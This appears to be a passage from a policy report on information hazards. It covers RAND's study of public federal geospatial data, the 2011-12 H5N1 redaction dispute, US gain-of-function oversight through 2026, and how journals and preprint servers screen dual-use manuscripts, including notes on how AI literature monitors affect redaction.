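RAND's researchers first worked through hypothetical attacks to see what an attacker would need to know. They then searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. RAND's mapping specialists initially thought that 493 of these, or 78 percent, might be relevant to an attacker. When they reviewed the datasets with colleagues who had studied the hypothetical attacks, only 36 of the 629, or 5.7 percent, seemed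 useful, and none was essential. Four, or 0.6 percent, were both useful and hard to replace.

The mapping specialists at first answered a looser question, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Even so, the fall from 493 to 36 suggests that people who know the material well but have not thought much about the attacker will flag far too much. A literature monitor that flags papers mainly by subject could easily make the same mistake.

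RAND applied these questions to the Environmental Protection Agency's Toxics Release Inventory, which lists the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release. It ranked the inventory low for usefulness because the information was neither current nor specific enough to plan an attack, and it found many other sources for the same data. Federal law also requires the agency to publish the inventory so that people know about the chemicals near their homes. Restricting it would have made those chemicals harder for the public to learn about and added almost no security.

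The uniqueness ranking partly reflected search effort. RAND gave a dataset the highest score for alternatives when many sources had the same information and the information was easy to re-create, and a middle score when an attacker would need more analysis to derive it. But RAND did not estimate how many hours an attacker would save.

RAND's 2004 press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, applied the figure of less than 1 percent to federal websites and databases in general, but the researchers had deliberately chosen datasets that looked sensitive. The share across all federal data is therefore probably even lower. However, the rankings were rough expert judgments, and four datasets could matter a great deal if the information in them were dangerous enough.

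### Were the removals justified?

RAND found 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn or put behind passwords since the attacks. These included all four datasets that RAND considered both useful and hard to replace. By this measure, the agencies had restricted every important dataset, along with 35 that ranked lower. RAND's researchers could not open two of the four because of the passwords, so their ranking of those two is less certain. They found earlier versions of another on a web archive, where an attacker could have found them too.

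In *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, an article for an advocacy group, Moulton (2004) took the study as proof that the removals were "unnecessary and unproductive". RAND was more cautious, as it thought the first removals may have been prudent and recommended that agencies reconsider the 35.

The public's losses were harder to assess. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, pointed out that boaters, fishing crews and oil companies need accurate nautical charts, and that emergency services need up-to-date maps. But RAND found little research that put a value on public access. It advised officials to identify the users and estimate, at least roughly, what they would lose. Restrictions on scientific papers raise the same problem, since nobody can easily count the experiments that researchers would have done if they had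 found the right paper.

RAND's low figure also applies only to individual datasets and does not show that the whole collection was equally harmless. The researchers left out new information that someone might create by combining sources, and did not rule out that an attacker could learn more from several pieces together than from each separately.

Of the 70 datasets that RAND placed in its medium and low categories of significance, about 40 percent were analytic tools, which combined information about many sites and let users compare them. RAND thought that such tools might improve an attacker's choice of target, though most would be easy to duplicate from other sources. It also found no compelling evidence that attackers try to choose the best possible target. An attacker who will accept any of several targets gains little from a ranking. However, RAND was studying attacks on physical sites,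 and someone choosing among hundreds of unfamiliar scientific papers might need a ranking much more.

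## The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

The databases and maps that worried officials in the 1980s and after 2001 held material that was already public. In late 2011 the US government faced the problem before publication, when officials could still influence which details of two scientific papers came out. An expert board advised them to withhold some. The plan failed in about four months, largely because nobody had a way to give the withheld details to the people who needed them.

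### Two experiments on bird flu

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that has devastated bird populations since 1997 and can kill people who catch it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and health officials wanted to know whether it could begin to. In 2006, a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for research on the question, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, first published in *Nature* in May 2012. NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who held posts at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The virologist Robert Webster, who sat on the 2006 panel, recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

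Both teams reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

The government turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose advice is not binding. It had created the board in response to the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Fink report, a National Academies study that named seven kinds of experiment deserving close scrutiny. In 2005, its first year, the board reviewed two papers on the 1918 influenza virus and recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who was acting chair in 2012, later had some regrets about that decision and wished the board had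 taken more time.

The board had also tried to prevent such last-minute disputes. In 2007 it recommended that the government help institutions report risky projects at the earliest stage and work out ways to communicate sensitive results, including restricted publication. The government did little about either recommendation because scientists resisted cumbersome new practices. Keim thought the H5N1 projects fell into at least two of the Fink report's seven categories, so even a simple check before funding would probably have caught them.

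### The advice to redact

On October 12, 2011, eight board members began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On November 21 they recommended a restriction for the first time, advising the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.

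The Department of Health and Human Services announced in late December that it would follow the advice. *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. They agreed in principle to redaction, publishing the papers with selected details removed, if the government built a system for giving those details to people with a legitimate need.

In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. Governments had to know that H5N1 might cause a pandemic, but the board thought they could act on the warning without the specifics being public. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first very uncomfortable with redaction and thought it "a slippery slope". He changed his mind after the data and the expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat.

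Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota and another board member, argued that publication cannot be reversed. If the board withheld the details and later decided they were harmless, the journals could still print them. But this argument for waiting is strong only if the details stay secret and the delay does little damage, and critics of the plan doubted that the delay would be harmless.

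Critics of redaction objected mainly that the details were useful. Officials who monitor wild viruses could look for dangerous changes, and vaccine developers could prepare for them. Many people who would want the information worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. To officials in Indonesia, for example, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, an American decision to redact sounded like an attempt to keep the information from them. The law professor David Fidler pointed out that the United States was also in the odd position of wanting to censor research it had paid for.

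### The reversal

In mid-February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work. They explained that the viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not understood. The participants recommended publishing both papers in full. Most of them were academic flu researchers, who were well placed to judge the scientific benefits but had no special expertise in how a terrorist or hostile state might use the results.

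NIH then asked the NSABB to reconsider. The board met on March 29 and 30, spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts and questioned the authors. It was also scheduled to receive a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

The majority gave its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also cited new evidence that knowing the specific changes might improve surveillance, and feared that redaction would damage international cooperation on flu. The second vote required Fouchier to clarify several scientific points and leave out any further information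 that would help someone combine high lethality with airborne spread.

Outsiders could not check all of this because the evidence about surveillance was not public. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the board did not elaborate on that evidence. Fouchier told reporters that his revised paper and another forthcoming study would explain part of it, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012).

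The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. They considered Fouchier's manuscript "immediately and directly enabling" and thought his viruses seemed as dangerous as the natural strain they came from. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, stressed that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, saw no new data that made the virus look less virulent. According to Keim, even the 12 who voted in favor were uneasy about this uncertainty.

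The dissenters also expected less benefit from publication. They doubted that viruses in nature would change the same way as those in the laboratory, and they pointed out that surveillance systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. They even thought that publication might distract surveillance workers from natural changes that mattered more.

### What the second vote measured

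The board had fewer options in March than in November. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that the government could not quickly set up a system for selective release. They concluded that they could recommend only publishing Fouchier's paper or not publishing it at all. Keim and several colleagues said afterward that they would still have preferred controlled access to some of the data.

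The vote of 12 to 6 is therefore weak evidence that the board had come to see the details as harmless. Some members may have thought so, while others may have preferred full publication to suppressing the paper entirely. Some dissenters might also have accepted a redacted version.

About a week and a half after the meeting, Osterholm sent a sharply worded letter to the board and to Amy Patterson, its director at NIH. Somebody leaked it to *Science* and *Nature* within days. Osterholm complained that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favor full publication. He also reported that Fouchier had described another result at the meeting, more worrying than those in the paper, and he predicted that the board would soon face the same dispute over a new manuscript. Patterson disagreed with the complaints, but Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, wrote to NIH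 and the White House asking how officials had reached their decisions.

Critics also questioned the board's independence, because NIH had funded the flu research, ran the board and gave grants to its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in favoring publication of both papers. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". These ties make it harder to rely on the majority's judgment, which rested partly on undisclosed evidence, though they do not show that it was wrong.

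*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why nobody built the access system

The original plan depended on tiered access, in which users receive different levels of detail after checks on who they are and why they want it. Someone would have had to decide which scientists and officials qualified, deliver the details securely and stop recipients from passing them on. According to Scientific American, Collins told the board that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to do this quickly.

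The export rules created a perverse incentive to publish in full. US export controls generally exempt published information, so anyone abroad could read a published paper, but sending the withheld part of a redacted paper to a foreign scientist might require a license. Under freedom-of-information laws, a foreign health ministry that received the details might also have to release them to anyone who asked. Including more countries in the system for sharing the details made it more useful for public health, but each country added another set of laws. Meanwhile, the Dutch government was looking into whether it could use its own export controls to block Fouchier's paper.

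Selective release could also have endangered an agreement that the WHO had brokered in 2011, after years of debate, under which countries share flu samples and information. A country that shares samples from its own outbreaks has an obvious grievance if the United States then decides which of that country's scientists may read the results.

The government had also started far too late, and it still had no system ready when the manuscripts arrived, more than four years after the board's 2007 report. In March, both the majority and the dissenters called for one. The majority expected researchers to produce findings unfit for wide release "in the very near future" and urged the government to build a system quickly. But once the two journals were going to print everything, flu researchers could read the papers there, and the most immediate reason for solving the legal problems disappeared. The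 government never built the system, although other organizations later set up controlled access to other kinds of sensitive biological information.

If the system had succeeded and gone on to serve many papers, it would have aggregated their withheld details in one archive. A single theft or dishonest user could then have exposed the details that experts most wanted to protect. Keeping each paper's details with its authors or journal would reduce that danger but make access slower and less consistent.

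### How much was already known

Redaction would have withheld information that was already partly public. Fouchier had described his results in Malta, and the board acknowledged that both teams had used well-known techniques. On a podcast in late March, Fouchier revealed that the two teams had found some of the same changes in the virus, which he said was "a shock to me and to Yoshi."

A conference talk usually leaves out some of what a reader would need to repeat an experiment, and Casadevall's concern was with printing "a recipe". An experienced flu researcher could probably have filled some of the gaps from earlier work, while somebody new to the field would have filled fewer. The board's statement includes no estimate of how much either could have filled in, so it is hard to judge whether redaction would have delayed a misuser by years or only slightly.

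The overlap between the two papers also complicates the dissenters' position. If they had won, *Science* would have withheld Fouchier's results, but *Nature* would still have published Kawaoka's, including some of the shared findings. This was not necessarily inconsistent, since the dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was more dangerous and the overlap was only partial. But the board made a separate recommendation on each manuscript. To know how much protection withholding Fouchier's paper would have provided, the board would have had to compare what a reader could learn from Kawaoka's paper alone with what they could learn from both papers.

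The majority's reasoning depended on aggregation even more directly. The majority feared the combination of lethality and airborne spread and was reassured because neither paper appeared to provide both. On that reasoning, a paper's risk depends partly on what else is in print, and a later publication can raise the risk of one the board has already approved. Osterholm raised this possibility within two weeks of the vote, when he warned about Fouchier's next manuscript. But journals cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have read, so the board would have had to anticipate the later result or try to stop it.

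### A redacted paper and a system that reads everything

Redaction removes a detail from one document. No search, however fast or thorough, can recover the detail if it appears nowhere else. When other documents contain a substitute, the protection depends on how likely a reader is to find one of those documents.

Suppose archaeologists omit the location of a newly discovered site from their report to protect it from looters, not knowing that three older articles on other subjects each contain enough information to locate it. A looter who reads a random 5 percent of the literature has about a 14 percent chance of coming across at least one of the three (1 − 0.95³). An AI system that reads everything and recognizes each relevant passage 80 percent of the time has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.2³), assuming its misses are independent. If it tends to overlook all three for the same reason,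 its chance could be as low as 80 percent, still nearly six times the looter's.

The archaeologists' redaction protects a fair amount against the looter but hardly at all against the machine. If the three articles did not exist, it would work equally well against both. Redaction is therefore still useful when a system can read the whole literature, but the choice of what to redact becomes much more important. An editor would have to know that a detail is absent from other papers, not just that few people have noticed it there.

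The example is too pessimistic for biology in one respect. A looter needs only a location, but misusing an experiment usually takes more than one missing detail. Someone who finds a substitute for one detail might still have the hardest part left to do.

A literature monitor could also find the redactions themselves. A redacted paper would presumably carry a notice that the full methods were available on request. By collecting these notices, the monitor could list the findings that experts had judged too dangerous to print, without recovering any of the withheld details. The H5N1 dispute similarly drew worldwide attention to two papers, and anyone who followed the news knew what kind of information the board wanted to withhold.

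Before asking authors to remove a detail, an editor could use the same technology to check whether other papers already contain it. If they do, redaction would slow down legitimate readers and protect very little. However, the check would produce a list of places to find the dangerous detail, much like the physicists' letter in the *Progressive* case, and the editor would have to keep that list secret.

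### US oversight since 2012

After the dispute, US officials concentrated on catching risky projects before researchers carried them out. On March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center in Baltimore, thought early review would be fairer to scientists and journals. Keim objected that the policy did not require disinterested reviewers.

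In early 2012, flu researchers voluntarily agreed to pause similar H5N1 experiments. In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing proposals that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. A separate 2014 policy made research institutions responsible for identifying dual-use research of concern.

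In May 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, issued a single policy to replace these rules. It would have sent more studies to special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). NIH explained that the policy had one category for dual-use research of concern and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus in a *New York Times* report by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research. Public accountability is hard to combine with protection against misuse, because a detailed public register of risky projects would also guide people to them.

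On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. According to the University of Maine, NIH then moved to end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and to suspend support for other such research. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order's wording was so vague and broad that it could curtail useful, less risky studies.

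The replacement took more than 14 months. The policy that OSTP approved on July 20, 2026, covers any biological agent, not just those on a list. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility and a change in the range of hosts, so the government would probably not fund the H5N1 experiments today, although reviewers may weigh the experiments' value for medical countermeasures. A single independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban, which partly meets Keim's objection to the 2012 policy.

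Besides banning experiments, the new policy addresses the risks of information. According to the text on ASPR's website, the harmful consequences it covers "could include an information hazard". Researchers must consider informational risks before they apply for funding, and their plans for reducing risk can include alerting journals before they submit a manuscript. An agency can therefore set conditions on communication before an experiment begins, which nobody had done in the H5N1 case. The policy gives journals only suggestions, such as considering stricter review for manuscripts about potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

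Its funding ban still applies to research with a biological agent. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless that work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns, so the ban would not normally apply to an AI system that reads and scores papers. The policy also has no rule for deciding when a collection of published papers is more dangerous than the individual papers.

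The policy will also create new collections of sensitive information. Funding agencies must send the review body the declarations researchers make about potentially dangerous proposals under consideration. They must also send the White House annual reports on the projects the body has reviewed, including any information institutions have reported about risky research that isn't federally funded. Together, these files could become a fairly complete guide to the most worrying pathogen research at federally funded institutions. The review body must omit security-sensitive information from its public reports, but the policy does not explain how officials should judge whether entries that look harmless separately become sensitive when combined. Because the government will hold the files, section 1.7(e) of the classification order might apply to them.

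In late 2026, researchers were still waiting to learn how the policy would work in practice. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until November 17, while another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and keeps research flagged in 2025 on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance.

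Lipsitch thought the policy could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, warned that stopping some of the broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The projects already on hold give some support to the worry about breadth. About half of the 40 were related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that people had feared from H5N1.

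## What journals did with manuscripts flagged for dual-use risk

On February 15, 2003, more than eight years before *Science* and *Nature* received the H5N1 manuscripts, 32 journal editors called on their colleagues to watch for papers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that the editors released their statement at a scientific meeting in Denver. Ron Atlas, then president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), said they were asking all journals "to begin to protect" sensitive information.

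*Dual dual-use research of concern* summarizes the editors' view that journals should set up a way to review worrying manuscripts, and should consider modifying or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society. The editors also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These aims conflict in the hardest cases, because the details that let a second laboratory check an experiment may also let someone misuse it, and each journal had to find its own balance. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reported that US and international journals still had no shared, consistent policy 14 years later.

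### How journals review a manuscript

Review usually begins when somebody flags the manuscript. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, reported that *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asked authors to identify their own work as possible dual-use research of concern. ASM put checkboxes on the form for its referees, the outside scientists who assess a manuscript. If a referee flagged a manuscript this way, the editor had to make sure that someone had considered the security concerns before the journal decided whether to publish.

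ASM has been unusually open about its process, which Arturo Casadevall and four colleagues described in a 2015 editorial and Gordon, Casini and colleagues described later in *Biorisk Management Case Study* (2023). ASM's 16 journals automatically search each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of agents on a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff or editors also go through a set of questions about how someone might misuse the work. If either check raises a concern, the editor in chief reviews the manuscript and may send it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

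The publisher Springer has a more general policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Where regulations exist, authors should disclose whether their study falls under them and, if it does, name the authority that approved it. Springer's editors may take expert advice or require a separate peer review of the dual-use risk. They decline to publish a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit, and they may correct, retract or remove a published one. Springer expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely" in a paper that is otherwise good enough to publish.

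An author's declaration is only useful if the author recognizes the problem. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that British researchers had held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008, and that very few of the scientists had thought about whether someone could misuse their research. An automatic search doesn't depend on the author's awareness, but it matches words, not ideas, so it will flag many harmless papers about a listed pathogen and may miss a dangerous idea in a paper that mentions none. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trade-off between screening quickly and catching cases that don't fit existing categories.

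Editors who are unsure about a manuscript may also have nobody to ask. The National Academies found no systematic process for editors to get advice from US government experts. ASM can call on people who have served on the NSABB, but a small journal of plant science or biochemistry probably cannot.

### What happened to the flagged manuscripts

As of February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, according to Gordon and colleagues, though it had published some with accompanying editorials. Other journals have a similar record. A 2011 survey reached 127 chief editors of about 292 life science journals, and Harris reported that only 11 of the editors had any experience with biosecurity review. None had refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone, according to Nightingale in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology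 Journals*, a 2015 letter responding to Casadevall's editorial.

Nightingale wrote partly to point out an exception, an editor who said at an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two manuscripts because it could not resolve its concerns about them. In one case the author had refused to make the changes she wanted and later published the paper elsewhere. Harris knew of no other such rejections in the decade or so before 2016, but she knew of two papers that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had published after the authors agreed to remove genetic sequence data.

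| Journals or editors | Period | Flagged | Modified | Rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM's journals | Up to February 2023 | Some, no total | 0 redacted | 0 | Gordon and colleagues |
| 127 chief editors | Up to 2011 | 11 editors had experience of review | No figure | 0 | Harris; Nightingale |
| One journal, as its editor described it | Up to 2008 | At least 2 | 0 | 2 | Nightingale |
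| *Journal of Infectious Diseases* | 2013 | At least 2 | 2 | 0 | Harris |

None of these figures is a rejection rate, because none comes with the number of manuscripts the journals received. The survey finding that no editor had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds effectively rests on 11 of the 127 editors, because the other 116 had no experience with biosecurity review and so had had little opportunity to refuse one.

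In a separate survey, researchers at a US environmental health institute contacted 400 randomly chosen life science journals and heard from 155. *One Study, Two Paths* reported that about 12 of the 155 (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and about nine (5.8 percent) had reviewed such a study in the previous five years. The journals that did not reply may well have been even less interested in the subject.

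Editors rarely used redaction. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) attributes this to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, which US researchers still followed. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were either fully open or classified. So when editors received a paper that might help someone make a virus more dangerous, they almost always published it in full. They usually asked the authors for more detail about safety and security, and often ran an editorial emphasizing the scientific value of the work. Such an editorial may reassure the public, but it also shows readers which paper worried the editors.

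### Are dangerous manuscripts rare, or does review miss them?

The simplest explanation for so few rejections is that very few manuscripts are dangerous enough to reject. Harris took this view and expected the number to stay small. She noted that the government had asked the NSABB to review only six manuscripts since creating the board, and that two of those were the H5N1 papers. Funders and universities may also stop or change some projects before anyone writes a paper. Nightingale pointed out that US rules had greatly strengthened review at this stage by 2015, at least for the 15 agents in the 2012 policy.

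Journals may also receive dangerous manuscripts without noticing. One editor in the survey of 155 journals had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Editors also have reasons not to look hard for such manuscripts. Harris thought editors saw restrictions on publication as an attack on a basic principle of science, the sharing and replication of results.

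A low rejection count may mainly reflect how editors weigh risks and benefits, rather than how well they detect dangers. An editor can recognize a danger and still decide that the benefits of publishing are greater, and ASM's editorials suggest that this has happened.

The published figures fit all of these explanations. But because so few editors have ever carried out a biosecurity review, their lack of rejections is poor evidence that the manuscripts were safe.

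Experts could provide better evidence by re-reviewing a random sample of manuscripts that journals had passed, without knowing what the journals had decided. The sample would have to be large. If the experts found nothing dangerous in 500 manuscripts, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Concentrating on manuscripts that an automatic search had flagged and an editor had then cleared would be more efficient, but it would miss papers that the search had overlooked.

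A journal could also agree to receive test submissions, which are manuscripts written to raise concerns without containing anything harmful. If its reviewers flagged 18 out of 20, they would probably catch most real cases of the same kind, but if they flagged only three, the journal's clean record would mean very little. It is hard to write a harmless manuscript that looks dangerous to an expert, and unpaid referees may resent spending a weekend reviewing a fake.

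ASM checks each manuscript in two ways, which allows an estimate of how many worrying manuscripts it misses that takes less work. Suppose the automatic search finds 10 manuscripts that experts later agree are worrying, and the people asking questions separately find eight, including four of the same 10. These people
 caught 40 percent of what the search caught. If they also caught 40 percent of all the worrying manuscripts, their eight imply a total of 20. The two checks found 14 between them, so both missed six. This assumes that the checks are independent. If both tend to catch the same obvious cases, the true number of misses is higher.

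All of these tests require experts to agree on what counts as dangerous, which the NSABB could not do for one of the H5N1 papers. They also require journals to keep records and share them. Greene and colleagues identified 380 organizations that fund, conduct, support or publish life science research, and found some evidence that 52 of them had a practice for managing biological risks. Even organizations with established practices rarely documented them formally, and many were reluctant to share them. *Why has not There been More Research of Concern?* describes a similar problem in the years after 2003, when several bodies called for such assessments but few explained publicly how anyone carried them out.

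According to Harris, participants in the 2008 meeting suggested an online database of past cases and their outcomes. Editors who see one difficult manuscript in a decade could learn a lot from it. But if it identified the papers, it would have the same drawback as a public register of risky projects. A version without titles or technical details would be safer, though less useful to an editor comparing a new manuscript with an old one.

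### One manuscript at a time

Under all of these procedures, editors judge each manuscript individually. They may compare it with published work, but usually not with forthcoming work. Journals keep submissions confidential, so if two journals receive manuscripts that are harmless separately but dangerous together, neither editor is likely to know. The H5N1 papers were an exception because the same board saw both.

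Review articles are harder to judge than experiments because they summarize existing research, and their value lies in how the author selects and arranges it. A referee who asks whether a review reveals a dangerous finding for the first time will nearly always conclude that it does not. The referee could instead ask what a competent newcomer could do with the review that they could not do with its sources in the same amount of time. Springer's policy covers manuscripts that "provide information" someone could misapply and does not require the information to be new, so it would allow this question, but it does not prompt anyone to ask it.

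ASM's automatic search would probably flag a review article about a listed pathogen just for naming it. The editor would then have to judge an article that cites a published paper for every fact, including many papers that other editors approved. Refusing it would be hard to justify to the author, and review articles are valuable because many scientists rely on them to keep up with a field. It might be more practical to ask the author to drop a comparison or ranking that adds little for legitimate readers.

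A search for worrying phrases works on text, but a dataset may be a table of numbers on another website, which the referees never open. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues warned in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) that large collections linking the genetic sequences of thousands of animal viruses to the viruses' properties might eventually help someone design a more dangerous virus by computer. No single entry in such a collection need be alarming, since the concern is about patterns across thousands of them.

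A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025) explained that human curators at the data repository Dryad examine every submission for sensitive or private data. If Dryad decides not to publish a dataset, its staff refer the authors to repositories with more controlled access. The H5N1 researchers had no such alternative to full publication. But curators who check one submission at a time, like editors, can miss the risk that someone could download two acceptable datasets and combine them.

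### Preprints

Musunuri and colleagues argued that preprints bypass journal review, a late safeguard, and that nobody can redact a preprint once it is on a public server. They put more of the responsibility on authors, who they said should weigh the risks and consult experts before posting.

Preprints bypass journal review, so the protection lost depends on how well that review identifies dual-use risks, and Musunuri and colleagues conceded that nobody knows how reliably it does. If it catches most dangerous manuscripts, preprints are a serious gap, but if it catches almost none, the loss is small and the better remedy is to review projects earlier, before there are results to post. In an October 2023 response to the White House science office, the publisher ASM supported earlier review, writing that institutions and funders should identify high-risk research well before publication, though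 it offered its own review process as a model for other journals.

Preprint servers already do some screening for dual-use risk. In September 2022, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum posted *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, which proposed helping them do more. It quoted Richard Sever, a founder of the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, who had called such screening "desirable" and said that it "already happens to an extent". The contributor suggested asking the servers what they lacked, such as people, software or money, and then supplying it. The contributor, who had about three hours' experience in biosecurity, also asked experts whether the idea was bad.

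The replies were mixed. One supporter valued the project mainly as a test of screening policy, which journals and other servers could copy if it succeeded and which would reveal reviewers' blind spots if it failed, but thought it would only very rarely stop dangerous information from spreading. Others worried about the cost of checking so many papers, about false alarms, and about authors learning to disguise risky work. A commenter who worked at iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, warned that there were no best practices for a server to adopt and advised treating the project as an experiment. Researchers have since used AI to survey preprints, which reduces the reading, but someone still has to decide what to post.

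Another commenter warned that screening could draw attention to the material it was meant to contain. If the servers published specific criteria for rejection, they could give less sophisticated bad actors "a curated list" of subjects that experts considered dangerous. If another site accepted the rejected papers, it would have an unusually high concentration of dangerous material. The commenter thought these risks were manageable and smaller than the benefits.

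Screening could concentrate dangerous papers considerably. Suppose a server receives 50,000 papers, five of them dangerous, and its screeners reject 50, including all five. If all 50 then appear on a small site that already holds 450 harmless papers, one paper in 100 on that site is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 among the original submissions. Someone looking for dangerous papers would have far less to read than if the server had accepted everything. This depends on the rejected authors choosing the same site, and many might give up, revise their papers or post them on different sites.

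The warning about public criteria conflicts with what some microbiologists had asked for. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) called on servers to adopt policies for dual-use research and make them transparent, partly so that scientists could trust the system. A server could meet most of this demand by publishing its procedure, including who makes the decisions, how authors can appeal and how many papers it rejects each year, while keeping the detailed technical criteria private. But authors would then not know exactly what to avoid, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the screeners were fair.

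### What publishers told the World Health Organization

On September 30, 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) met with journal editors, representatives of major publishers and a preprint publisher. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, the editors and publishers described much the same process as before, in which authors make declarations, experts review the manuscript and staff refer difficult cases upward. More than 22 years after the editors' statement, they still defined dual-use research differently, and many researchers were still unaware of the problem. The participants concluded that journals needed more consistent ways to assess risk.

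They also discussed alternative publication routes as a weakness. More consistent standards would make it harder for an author to take a rejected manuscript to another journal, as happened with the one the editor described in 2008, but would do little to stop the author from posting it online.

The participants counted AI among the emerging technologies that complicate assessment. They wanted more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code. The data and code matter because the text of a paper may be the least useful part for someone with bad intentions. For example, a manuscript about an AI model for biology might describe the method in general terms that raise no concern, while the code and training data would let a reader run the model or build another. To assess it, a journal would need a referee who understands both biology and machine learning and has time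 to examine the files.

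## Three machine-made surveys of dual-use research

Journal editors assess manuscripts one at a time, but between 2019 and 2026 three groups of researchers used software to assess hundreds or thousands of papers at once. One group wanted to help journals decide which manuscripts to send to an expert, another wanted to tell policymakers how much research a new rule might affect, and the most recent wanted to learn how much dual-use material a preprint server holds. The groups also made different choices about what to publish.

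### A screening aid for journals

A team from the University of Illinois and Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency, trained software to recognize dual-use papers. Ting, Caswell and colleagues (2019) explained in *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* that journals and funders relied on people to read submissions for material that someone could misuse. The team wanted the software to recommend papers for an expert to review, and left the decision to the expert.

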